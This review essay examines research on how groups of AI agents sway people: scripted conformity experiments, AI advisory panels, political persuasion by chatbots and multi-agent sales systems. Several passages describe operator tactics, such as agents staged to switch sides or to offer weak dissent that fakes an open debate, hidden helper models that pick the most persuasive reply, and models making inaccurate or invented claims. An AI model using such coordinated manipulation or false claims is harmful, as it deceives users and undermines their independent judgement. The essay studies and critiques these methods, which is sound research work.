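On factual statements, unanimous opposition produced the largest absolute movement. Lee and Lee measure the gap with g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary). They report g = 1.04 between unanimous and spreading opposition, and 0.75 between unanimous opposition and a lone dissenter. Both differences are statistically reliable, but the values are somewhat high because they leave out the variation that comes from some people being more changeable than others. Including it would lower them to about 0.86 and 0.62.

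However, absolute movement is a poor measure of persuasion because it counts movement away from the agents as well as towards them. The averages for unanimous opposition imply about 28 points of movement towards the agents and 12 away from them, compared with about 21 and 7 with a lone dissenter. Unanimous agents therefore moved people more in both directions, and over a third of the extra movement was away from the agents. Net movement, which is what a persuader would care about, did not differ reliably between the arrangements, and neither did the share of people who changed sides.

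The arrangement made almost no difference to the averages on value questions, possibly because people don't look to chatbots for their values. But the agents also argued differently on these questions, appealing to social approval and reputation instead of evidence, which could also explain the weaker effect.

On value questions, 36 of 86 people held a firmer version of their original opinion after every round when at least some agents started on their side, compared with 7 of 41 when all the agents opposed them. The averages don't show this difference, and Lee and Lee don't test it, but it is larger than chance would usually produce. The two agents that agreed with people may have strengthened their opinions more than the dissenting agent weakened them.

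### Before and after the agents switched

The arrangement with spreading opposition was identical to the one with a lone dissenter for the first two rounds, so the two groups should have given similar answers up to that point, but their answers on factual statements differed.

| Factual statements | Net movement after round 2 | Net movement after round 4 | Gain in confidence after round 2 | Gain in confidence after round 4 |
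|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent opposes throughout | 13.0 | 13.7 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| Opposition spreads from round 3 | −0.3 | 8.4 | 17.9 | 28.0 |

After two rounds of the same treatment, the groups were 13 points apart in net movement, more than any gap between the three arrangements at the end. Chance can produce such a gap, though not often. The groups may also have differed in how many people began with the wrong answer, since those people had a good reason to move. Some of the movement towards the agents may therefore have been learning and some of it deception, but Lee and Lee do not separately analyse the people who began with the wrong answer.

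It is fairer to compare the groups only from the point when agents began to switch sides. From the second round to the fourth, people who watched the opposition spread moved 8.7 points towards it, while those with a lone dissenter moved 0.7. Most of the larger shift came in the last round, when the participant's final supporter switched sides. Asch's participants also gave way more when an ally joined the majority. The 8-point difference suggests that watching agents change sides is persuasive, but with 43 people in each group, it could easily be chance.

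Lee and Lee report that people who saw opposition spread ended up reliably more confident than people with a lone dissenter. In their follow-up paper on cognitive bias, they suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence. But the confidence result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because about three quarters of the final gap was already there after round 2, before any agent had switched.

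### No test of conversion

Lee and Lee see hints of conversion in the lone dissenter's results. On factual statements, 14 of 43 people were closer to the dissenter's view after every round than they had been at the start, compared with 10 of 41 people who faced three opponents. A difference of four people is weak evidence of conversion. Participants also rated how much pressure had made them answer against their true belief, and how much their belief had really changed. Neither rating differed reliably between the arrangements of agents.

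Lee and Lee's participants gave their last opinion right after the fourth round, in a session that lasted about half an hour. Like Song and colleagues, Lee and Lee did not question their participants again later, whereas Mackie went back to her students after a week. Lee and Lee acknowledge that they cannot confirm lasting change and recommend longer studies.

In the lone-dissenter arrangement, the other two agents argued for the participant's side, so it cannot serve as the missing single-agent control. Three opponents also made more arguments against the participant than one did. Their larger effect could therefore come from the extra arguments, the lack of agents supporting the participant, or the sight of a united group.

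### Persuasive or suspicious

Some participants treated an agent's change of sides as evidence for its new position. One wrote, "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something." Another said that the dissenter's point "finally clicked" as more agents took it up. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an earlier study with a similar result, in which watching a humanoid robot persuade another agent changed people's liking for a topic more than direct persuasion did. An agent that changes sides can be convincing because it seems to have had a reason to resist.

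Other participants found the switches confusing, and one admitted going along without being convinced. In the follow-up paper, which analyses the same 127 people, Lee and Lee report that unexplained switches made some participants suspect that the agents were jumping on a bandwagon or following a plan. The switches were in fact planned. The agents had instructions to acknowledge the change and cite the dissenter's earlier point, but such a sentence is easy to write and doesn't show why an agent switched.

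Some people dismissed the agents that agreed with them as "yes-men" and regarded the dissenter as more independent, especially when it offered details they could check. All three agents were the same model with different instructions, so the dissenter was no more independent than the others. On factual statements, people's trust in the agents averaged 4.8 out of 7 when one agent dissented, 4.1 when opposition spread and 3.5 when all three opposed them. People unsurprisingly preferred groups in which two agents took their side, but they rated the dissenter only slightly lower than the supportive agents, so they did not seem to hold its disagreement against it.

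One quoted comment doesn't fit the study's design, because the participant supposedly faced three opposing agents but wrote that all the AIs had "aligned with what I already thought". Either the comment came from someone in another arrangement, or the agents did not always oppose people as intended. Lee and Lee cite it as evidence that agreement among the agents made people feel secure in their opinions, but it can't support that claim if the agents were arguing against the participant.

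In the follow-up, Lee and Lee propose several safeguards, none of which they have tested. Interfaces could show whether agents share sources or memory, and designers could stop agents from changing position merely because other agents have. An app could also ask users to pause when a group converges quickly. Lee and Lee also describe a less obvious tactic, in which an operator has agents make extreme arguments against a belief to provoke reactance and strengthen the belief.

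### Dissent as a protection

A dissenting minority may help people think even when it is wrong. In a 1983 experiment by Charlan Nemeth and Joel Wachtler, participants looked for a figure hidden in more complicated drawings. Participants who heard a minority's answers found more correct solutions that nobody had mentioned than participants who heard a majority's, whether or not the minority was right. This is a reason to put a dissenter in a group on purpose. The usual method is to appoint a devil's advocate, but people in that role often don't believe what they are saying, and they risk harming their careers by annoying powerful colleagues, a risk that a chatbot doesn't face.

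Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied 96 people in groups of four. Three members of each group played senior staff and one played a junior who disagreed with them. In one version, an AI agent questioned the majority's view in the chat after every eight messages. The agent improved the atmosphere and made people more satisfied.

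In another version, the junior could also send the agent a private message, which the agent reworded and posted as its own, so the others could not tell which objections came from the junior. Juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Hiding the source of an objection may protect the person who makes it, but it also prevents others from crediting that person or answering them directly.

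An earlier study by the same team, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), quotes a junior who felt less isolated with an AI devil's advocate: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another junior doubted it was worth the effort if the group reached the same decision anyway. Participants described the AI's effect on decisions as subtle.

Because the pressure in both studies came from people, neither shows that a dissenting agent protects someone from a group of coordinated agents. Lee and Lee's experiment comes close to testing this only in the third round of spreading opposition, when two agents opposed the participant and one still offered support. A proper test would keep that arrangement for a whole discussion and compare it with three opposing agents, using false claims so that resistance counts as success.

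A dissenting agent can also mislead people. In Lee and Lee's study, a lone dissenter instructed to argue against whatever people believed, true or not, moved them nearly 14 points on factual statements. An operator who controls every agent in a chat can also have the dissenter raise weak objections that the others easily answer. The user would then see what looks like an open debate, though the operator had already decided the outcome.

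## Panels of AI advisers on questions with a right answer

Following a group of AI agents can be sensible when a question has a right answer and the agents tend to make different mistakes, because the majority is then right more often than any one agent. Suppose three agents are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently. All three are right 34.3 percent of the time and exactly two are right 44.1 percent, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. With five such agents, the majority is right 83.7 percent of the time.

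The size of the majority matters too. If three independent advisers are each right 70 percent of the time, they are right about 93 percent of the time when they all agree. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time, because the dissenter cancels out one of the other two. The same is true of a three-to-two split. A careful person would therefore readily follow a unanimous panel but treat a one-vote majority like a single opinion, and would trust the panel less if its advisers tend to make the same mistakes.

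### Answer, advice, answer

Psychologists often use a method called the judge-advisor system to study how people respond to advice. The participant, or judge, answers a question alone, then hears the opinions of one or more advisers and answers again. The first answer lets the experimenter distinguish participants who followed the advice from those who already agreed with it.

On a yes-or-no question, if the first answer and the advice differ, one of them must be right. Researchers use two measures of how well people handle these disagreements:

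- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the advice when it is right and their first answer was wrong.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong.

Suppose someone disagrees with an AI adviser on 20 questions, and the adviser is right on 12 of them while she is right on 8. If she switches to the adviser's answer on 6 of the 12, her relative AI reliance is 50 percent. If she keeps her own answer on 6 of the 8, her relative self-reliance is 75 percent. On the other 2, she gives up a correct answer for a wrong one, which is overreliance.

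Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance should be read together. A person who always follows advice scores 100 percent on the first and 0 on the second, and a person who never follows it scores the reverse, but neither person is distinguishing good advice from bad. How well someone does that is measured by the gap between how often they switch to correct advice and how often they switch to wrong advice. In the example, the gap is 50 − 25 = 25 percentage points.

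People with one AI adviser tend to stick to their own answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments on topics from skin cancer to deepfake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to correct advice 34 percent of the time and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 20 percent of the time.

### One, three or five advisers

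Yuta Tsuchiya and Yukino Baba of the University of Tokyo applied the judge-advisor method to panels of AI advisers in *More Isn't Always Better*. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind, each based on a short profile with details such as age, education and working hours. The three kinds were: whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, and whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Participants' first answers were right 64 percent of the time.

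In the main experiment, 260 of these people received advice from one, three or five AIs. Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple program that makes predictions through a series of questions about the data. Tsuchiya and Baba picked trees that were each right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70 percent. GPT-4o then turned the three factors that mattered most to each prediction into a short explanation. The advisers appeared one after another, and participants had to identify the factors each had stressed, so they could not skip the advice.

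On the income task, final accuracy averaged 70.6 percent with one adviser and 73.7 percent with three. On the dating task, median accuracy was 64 percent with one adviser and 68 percent with three. Both differences were statistically reliable, but they amount to at most two more correct predictions out of 50. On the reoffending task, panel size made no reliable difference. Five advisers were not reliably better than one on any task.

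Tsuchiya and Baba think that larger panels gave people too much conflicting information to handle. Another possibility is that the fourth and fifth advisers had little to add, because all the trees had learned from the same 500 cases. The published averages imply that three advisers agreed on roughly 54 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the task, whereas independent advisers would have agreed on 37 percent. This implies that their errors had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5, similar to that in panels of different language models. At a correlation of 0.4, three advisers are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and five are equivalent to 1.9. With only 26 to 32 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed such a small gain.

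The experiment also had no control in which a single adviser reported the predictions and explanations of three models. Three advisers gave three predictions and three explanations, while one adviser gave one of each, so the extra information may account for the whole improvement.

### Unanimous and divided panels

Participants reacted far more to whether the advisers agreed than to how many there were. The table shows what happened when people disagreed with a three-adviser panel. "Split" means that two advisers outvoted the third.

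| Task | Switched to a correct unanimous panel | Switched to a correct split panel | Kept a correct answer against a wrong unanimous panel | Kept a correct answer against a wrong split panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Participants who had started with the right answer about someone's income abandoned it 79 percent of the time when all three advisers were wrong, and 40 percent of the time when only two were.

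Unanimity made people accept more correct advice and more wrong advice, but hardly helped them tell the two apart. On income, they switched to a unanimous panel's answer 90 percent of the time when it was right and 79 percent when it was wrong. On reoffending the figures were 54 and 58 percent, and on dating 59 and 68 percent. Accuracy still rose after unanimous advice on reoffending and dating, because a unanimous panel was usually right. Among people who had disagreed with the panel on income, 57 percent of final answers were right when the panel was unanimous and 51 percent when it was split. The paper marks this difference as significant in a table but reports no difference in the text.

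Some of the effect of unanimity may come from the cases themselves. Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when the advisers agreed. The advisers presumably agreed on profiles that looked clear-cut and split on ambiguous ones. If a profile strongly suggests a low income but the person in fact earned a lot, every adviser is likely to be wrong, and a participant who guessed correctly has little reason to stick with that answer. To isolate the effect of unanimity, an experimenter would have to show different people the same profile and script whether the advisers agree, as Asch scripted his accomplices' answers.

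The same problem affects the results for five advisers. The next table shows how often participants who disagreed with a single adviser, or with the majority of five, changed their answer to match.

| Task | One adviser | Five, unanimous | Five, four against one | Five, three against two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 43% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

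A single dissenter among five reliably weakened the majority's influence on reoffending and dating. On income, the drop could be due to chance.

This independence did not always help people. On reoffending, those who had disagreed with the panel ended up right 67 percent of the time when the panel was unanimous, but only 37 percent when it had one dissenter. With a dissenter, they accepted correct advice about half as often and were no better at resisting wrong advice. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend that designers highlight minority views to prompt reflection, but here people's answers were worse with a dissenter, even if they did reflect more.

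The figures for resisting a wrong panel of five are particularly uncertain. In the reoffending task with one dissenting adviser, relative self-reliance averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.53. Scores between 0 and 1 can vary that much only in a sample of ten or fewer, so at most ten of the 27 participants contributed to this average. Many of the others probably never faced a case where they were right and four of the five advisers were wrong.

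When the panel split three to two, accuracy did not improve on any task, and confidence fell on the income and reoffending tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion. It fits that explanation that people followed a three-to-two majority less often than a lone adviser, although the two deserve equal weight if advisers err independently. But the advisers probably split on the hardest profiles, where each was right less than 70 percent of the time, so ignoring them may have been reasonable. Participants also did not rate five advisers as more confusing than one, although the questionnaire asked about all 50 cases together and could have missed confusion over the closest votes.

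### Names and faces

The other 88 participants received advice from three AIs with human names, photographs of faces and a conversational style. In a separate check with 61 people, these changes made the advisers seem more human. Ratings of whether they had a personality rose from 1.39 to 4.07 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The human-like advisers did not make people more accurate or more inclined to follow advice. On income, participants with the human-like panel switched to the majority in 63 percent of disagreements, compared with 64 percent for the plain panel. On dating, the figures were 52 and 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

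People with human-like advisers felt more in control of their decisions about income, with an average rating of 3.87 compared with 3.14 for people with the plain three-adviser panel. But people with a single plain adviser also averaged 3.87, so the plain panel's rating may just have been unusually low. The comparison is also weaker than a fully randomized one, because Tsuchiya and Baba recruited the human-like group separately and reused the plain group from the main experiment.

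Names and faces may matter more for some people than others. On questions about income, participants who felt more pressure from the human-like advisers followed them more often. One of these participants complained that the third agent, William, "felt a bit pushy".

### Evidence or pressure

Song and colleagues found that with more agents, people felt more pressure to agree on social issues but did not feel more persuaded. Tsuchiya and Baba present their results as a counterexample, since their participants took agreement among AIs as a sign of correctness. One participant, who had five advisers for a question about reoffending, wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Another described the decision as a majority vote.

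Their statistical evidence for this is weak. They tested whether people who felt more pressure, or who rated the AI as more intelligent than themselves, switched to its answer more often. With two measures, three tasks and three panel sizes, the main experiment produced 18 correlations. Three were significant, when about one would be expected by chance. Pressure correlated significantly with switching only in the five-adviser panels on reoffending. Perceived intelligence did so with three advisers on reoffending and, according to the published table, with five advisers on income. In the text they write three advisers on income instead, but the correlation for that panel in the table is slightly below zero, so the text is probably wrong.

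Participants felt little pressure, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and it did not reliably grow with the number of advisers. Pressure is therefore unlikely to explain why people deferred to unanimous panels so often. A few did mention it, including a participant in a dating panel who wrote, "When the AI panels formed a majority, I felt I had to go along."

The two studies may have found different results because their questions were of different types. Someone guessing a stranger's income knows that there is a right answer and that he may not have it, so three agreeing forecasts look like evidence. Someone discussing self-driving cars can accept every fact the agents mention and still weigh safety against freedom differently. He can see from their agreement what they favour, but that gives him little reason to change his mind. Lee and Lee's experiment fits this explanation, since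 unanimous agents influenced people much more on factual statements than on value questions.

But the studies also differed in how much information extra agents added. Song and colleagues' extra agents brought no new arguments, while each decision tree made its own prediction, which could be useful even to a person who felt no social influence. To test whether the type of question matters, researchers would have to ask the same people both kinds of question, with the same agents and the same number of arguments.

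Unlike the chatbots that people now consult, the trees in these panels could not answer questions or defend their predictions. GPT-4o only put their reasons into words. A panel of current language models could argue with a doubtful user and might be more accurate, but mistakes its members shared could also be more convincing.

### Second opinions from other chatbots

Some people already put the same question to several chatbots. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI legal advice, found 15 posts (9.8 percent) that described this practice. One user had the models "argue with each other" to expose mistakes.

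A second chatbot may be better at confirming a right answer than at correcting a wrong one. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 that was right about half of them. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. People who consulted more AI sources, such as another chatbot or an AI search summary, were more accurate when the chatbot was right, but not reliably more or less accurate when it was wrong.

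This would be expected if AI systems share mistakes, and Yazan and colleagues had deliberately written questions that chatbots tend to get wrong. However, participants chose whether to look further, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers also did not directly test whether a second AI helped more when the first was right.

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, assigned second opinions at random. Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15. They saw the advice before giving any answer, because many real tools work this way. Lu and colleagues therefore counted all answers that matched wrong advice as overreliance and all answers that differed from correct advice as underreliance.

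In an experiment with 428 people, a second opinion from another person reduced overreliance on the AI but increased underreliance, and participants' accuracy did not change. When the other person disagreed with the AI, participants trusted the AI less, whether or not it was right. Agreement between the two did not increase trust, whereas the unanimous panels in Tokyo did.

A further 516 people took part in a version that labeled the second opinion as coming from either another person or another AI model. The label made no reliable difference. In two of the four groups that received second opinions, people were less accurate than those who received none.

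All of these second opinions really came from crowd workers, so the experiment tested how people reacted to the label "another AI model", not the value of a second model. Some of the opinions were also poor. The workers who agreed with the AI least often did so on only 30 percent of the reviews. Since the AI was wrong on 25 percent, these workers were right on at most 55 percent.

In their last experiment, with 336 people, Lu and colleagues let participants request second opinions. Those who requested at least one relied less on the AI's wrong advice without rejecting correct advice more often, but only if the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. People may know roughly when they need help, though those who ask may also be more careful to begin with.

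Using one AI to check another can make people less careful. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers using the full source document, relevant passages found by a tool, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. The passages let people work faster without losing quality. The explanations also saved time, but people relied on them too much and became less accurate.

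Even a single AI system can seem to offer several opinions if it gives a separate recommendation for each type of data it uses. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared this format with one combined recommendation. People who saw separate recommendations were less likely to override the AI when it was wrong.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Tsuchiya and Baba's participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice, which chatbots rarely require. This may have reduced the panel's influence, as writing down a first answer reduced the group's influence on Deutsch and Gerard's participants. People who see a unanimous panel without answering first might follow it even more often.

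*AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments with AI advice, reports that committing to an answer before seeing the advice reduces blind acceptance more reliably than explanations do. But three methods of making people think before accepting advice failed among 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among those who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often find the most effective methods frustrating, so an app that requires users to answer before every reply might soon lose them.

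Berger and colleagues propose keeping human and AI judgments separate. A person and an AI answer independently, and if they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. When applied to ten existing datasets, this procedure was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

When the AI was right in a disagreement, the second person sided with it 71 percent of the time. People who received the AI's advice directly switched to the right answer about half as often. The second person was worse at rejecting the AI's wrong answers, but the AI was right 77 percent of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. The procedure would be less useful with a less accurate AI, and it needs a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

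According to *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), language models agreed more often on medical questions when they consulted each other, but their agreement became less useful for deciding which questions a human should take over.

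## Persuasion by one agent and by agents with divided roles

Tsuchiya and Baba built their panels to inform people, but an operator can also instruct AI agents to change someone's mind, which a single agent already does well.

### What one agent achieves

Two of the largest experiments appeared in late 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. In the *Science* paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

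People who talked with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 ended up 10.5 points closer to its side than the control group. A 200-word message from the same model moved people 6.9 points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained, so some of the change counts as conversion. Neither Song's nor Lee's team could show conversion for groups of agents.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what made the models more persuasive.

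| Change to the AI | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of one from August 2024 | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Arguments tailored to the person | 0.4 |

Statements that were factual, or at least sounded factual, had a large influence. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. But the models also made more mistakes when they relied on such statements. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

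The researchers estimated that an operator who combined the most persuasive settings could move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. An AI with these settings would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

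*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports experiments on elections. In one, about 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. When the conversation was about policy, the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. Science in Poland, which spoke to Czarnek, described these effects as roughly four times those of traditional advertising in 2016 and 2020.

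Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect lasted a month. The shift reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which most voters probably had weaker opinions than on Trump.

In a Canadian experiment, some participants talked with an AI instructed to avoid facts and evidence. Support for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, rose by 7.2 percentage points after conversations with an AI that supported him, but by only 2.5 points when that AI was told to avoid facts. Avoiding facts did not reliably weaken the effect on vote choice for his opponent, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in a similar experiment in Poland. Vargiu and Nai add that chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-leaning candidates.

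Some experiments have not found AI to be persuasive. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) had 266 people debate controversial topics with a chatbot or read its arguments, and their opinions barely changed. The chatbot moved towards their views instead, so it may not have opposed them much. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found that texts by the older GPT-4 changed opinions no more than neutral texts did. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive conversations were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

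### Campaign ads and human experts

Newer models have compared well with human persuaders. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. In the first, conversations with an AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. These are changes in the share of supporters, so they are not comparable with Hackenburg's points on a 100-point scale.

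The video lasted at most a minute, while the AI typically wrote 614 words over seven turns, so the AI's advantage may come partly from more time and more arguments. But more facts did not always help, since the instruction to use evidence, copied from Hackenburg's experiments, reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues, did research in advance and stood to win £1,000. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. This suggests that much of the AI's advantage came from how much information it could supply. The AI was also nearly three times as effective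 as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

A group of agents thus has to beat a single agent that already outperforms human experts. It is less clear how much these findings matter outside experiments. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real influence. Lin's participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, unlike the Reddit users whom researchers secretly tried to persuade with AI-written comments.

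### Why people argue less with an AI

An AI may also persuade people because they resist it less than they would resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever the participant preferred. Some participants believed they were talking with an AI, and others with a person.

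Participants who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They openly disagreed less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. People who argue have to keep thinking of reasons for their position, which strengthens it. For example, someone who prefers morning exercise and hears that evening workouts relieve stress might reply that it is easier to get motivated before work, and become a little more convinced of this by saying it.

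Participants in pilot studies rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many thought that it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in its code, so they may have seen little point in trying to change its mind. Three further tests support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when Tomaino told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and also when they had the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when they read a message they could not answer. If people just trusted an AI more than a person, the advantage should have remained in that last test.

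The advantage may not extend to every kind of belief. PsyPost reported on research in which talking with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories whether or not they recognised it as an AI.

Tomaino's participants each had one partner, and a group of agents could change the result in either direction. If one AI seems impossible to persuade, arguing with three that agree may seem even less worthwhile. Three agents can also raise several points before the person replies, so the person might leave most of them unanswered. Even with a single agent, people in the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le typically wrote only 68 words.

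On the other hand, some of Song's participants felt that the agents were ganging up on them, and people who feel attacked have a reason to defend themselves. When agents in a group change sides, they also show that AI agents can be persuaded, which made people more argumentative in Tomaino's experiments. The spreading opposition in Lee and Lee's study might therefore have encouraged some participants to argue with the agents that still seemed undecided. A united group may also look as if it has an agenda, which would probably make it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that models were less persuasive when people thought they were politically biased.

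Researchers could test whether the number of agents affects how often people object by having one agent and a group of three present the same arguments. They would also have to measure opinions, because people who object less are not necessarily persuaded. Song and colleagues' single agent did not move people towards its position when it disagreed with them.

### Ways to divide the work

Several agents trying to persuade someone can each make a different argument. One agent in favour of a new tram line might talk about traffic, another about air quality and a third about shops. Song and colleagues divided their five arguments in this way. People may pay more attention when each argument comes from someone new, as Harkins and Petty found with human speakers.

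Agents can also claim different kinds of expertise. Agents playing an engineer, a doctor and a shopkeeper could each seem more believable on their own aspect of the tram line than one agent that covers everything. If one model plays all three roles, however, the agent playing the engineer knows no more about engineering than the other two.

In a third arrangement, only one agent talks to the person while others help it out of sight. They might look up information, interpret the person's reactions or check a reply before the person reads it. This help can improve the speaker's messages, but it cannot create group pressure or make a claim look more widely shared, because the person sees only one agent. Several visible agents can have both effects, and they can also have hidden helpers.

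The distinction also affects how people might protect themselves. Someone who faces five visible agents may notice that they always agree and begin to doubt them. When the helpers are hidden, the person sees what looks like an ordinary chat with one assistant and doesn't get that warning sign.

### A sales team with simulated customers

*Persuasion Games with Large Language Models* (Ramani et al., 2024) describes an early system with divided roles that tried to sell insurance, credit cards and investments. One sales agent spoke to the customer, while hidden agents judged the customer's mood and objections, suggested an approach, retrieved documents and checked facts. The sales agent ran on GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which much stronger models have since replaced.

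The customers were 25 personas played by GPT-4o, or by GPT-4 when GPT-4o was unavailable. The personas filled in surveys before and after each conversation and decided whether to buy. The researchers gave them a random emotion in 300 conversations and a neutral mood in another 75.

Ramani and colleagues report a 71 percent positive shift in views among customers with a neutral mood and 56 percent among those with an emotion. Customers made a favourable decision in 35 percent of neutral conversations and 28 percent of emotional ones, a gap that could easily be chance. Favourable decisions also included expressing interest or visiting a website, and only 4 percent of neutral customers and 2 percent of emotional ones bought anything.

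Ramani and colleagues say that collaboration between agents made their system significantly more persuasive, but their results do not support this. The same team of agents conducted the neutral conversations they call the baseline, so the comparison shows how a customer's mood affected the outcome. They did not report how the sales agent did without the hidden agents, which would have shown what the hidden agents added. Dalmiere and colleagues repeat this mistake when they cite the 71 percent as evidence that the system substantially outperformed single agents.

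Even a fair comparison with simulated customers would be weak evidence of how people respond. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models try to persuade each other and found that meaningless padding or a repeated conclusion could work as well as coherent reasoning. A system with several agents may simply produce longer messages, and the extra length might persuade an AI customer when a human customer would lose patience.

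### A hidden helper tested on people

The *Science* experiments tested hidden help more fairly and with real people. In some conversations, one model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Participants saw only the chosen reply. Other participants talked with the same kind of model without the second model's help, a comparison missing from Ramani and colleagues' paper.

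With two publicly downloadable Llama models, the helper added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. It raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With commercial models, the helper added only 0.6 points to an average of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the helper less to choose from.

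With the helper, the Llama models also made 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, this would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points, so most of the gain seems to come from better choices rather than more claims. However, the 0.30 figure comes from comparing instructions and may not apply here. The helper also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

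An AI helper does not always change people's minds, especially if that is not its purpose. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), an AI suggested to one of two people in a political chat how to phrase their messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, but neither person's policy positions changed.

### More sources or better arguments

Most claims that several agents persuade better than one are based on comparisons between a larger system and a smaller one, without a single-agent control. The larger system makes more points, and it usually also has more chances to answer an objection and uses more computing power.

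Differences in information alone could produce a large apparent group effect. Across all the *Science* experiments, one agent made an average of 5.6 checkable claims per conversation. Five agents that each made as many would make 28 in total, or 22.4 more. If each claim added 0.30 points, the group would move people 6.7 points further than one agent:

22.4 × 0.30 ≈ 6.7

One agent making all 28 claims would also have gained those 6.7 points, though a researcher might attribute them to group pressure. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because later claims may repeat earlier ones and people stop reading. With some models it could be negative, as GPT-4.1's results suggest.

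The single-agent control has to use the group's actual messages, because the group's claims may be better even when every condition has the same number of claims. An agent with a hidden fact-checker may avoid an embarrassing mistake, and an agent that reads its partners' messages can pick an argument they missed.

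## Emotional support, belonging and dependence with several AI companions

Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, so they gain when people keep coming back, whereas an agent that sells insurance needs the customer's attention only until the sale. In apps with group chats, such as Nomi.AI, several companions might make a person more likely to keep coming back than one would, or less likely if each relationship is shallower.

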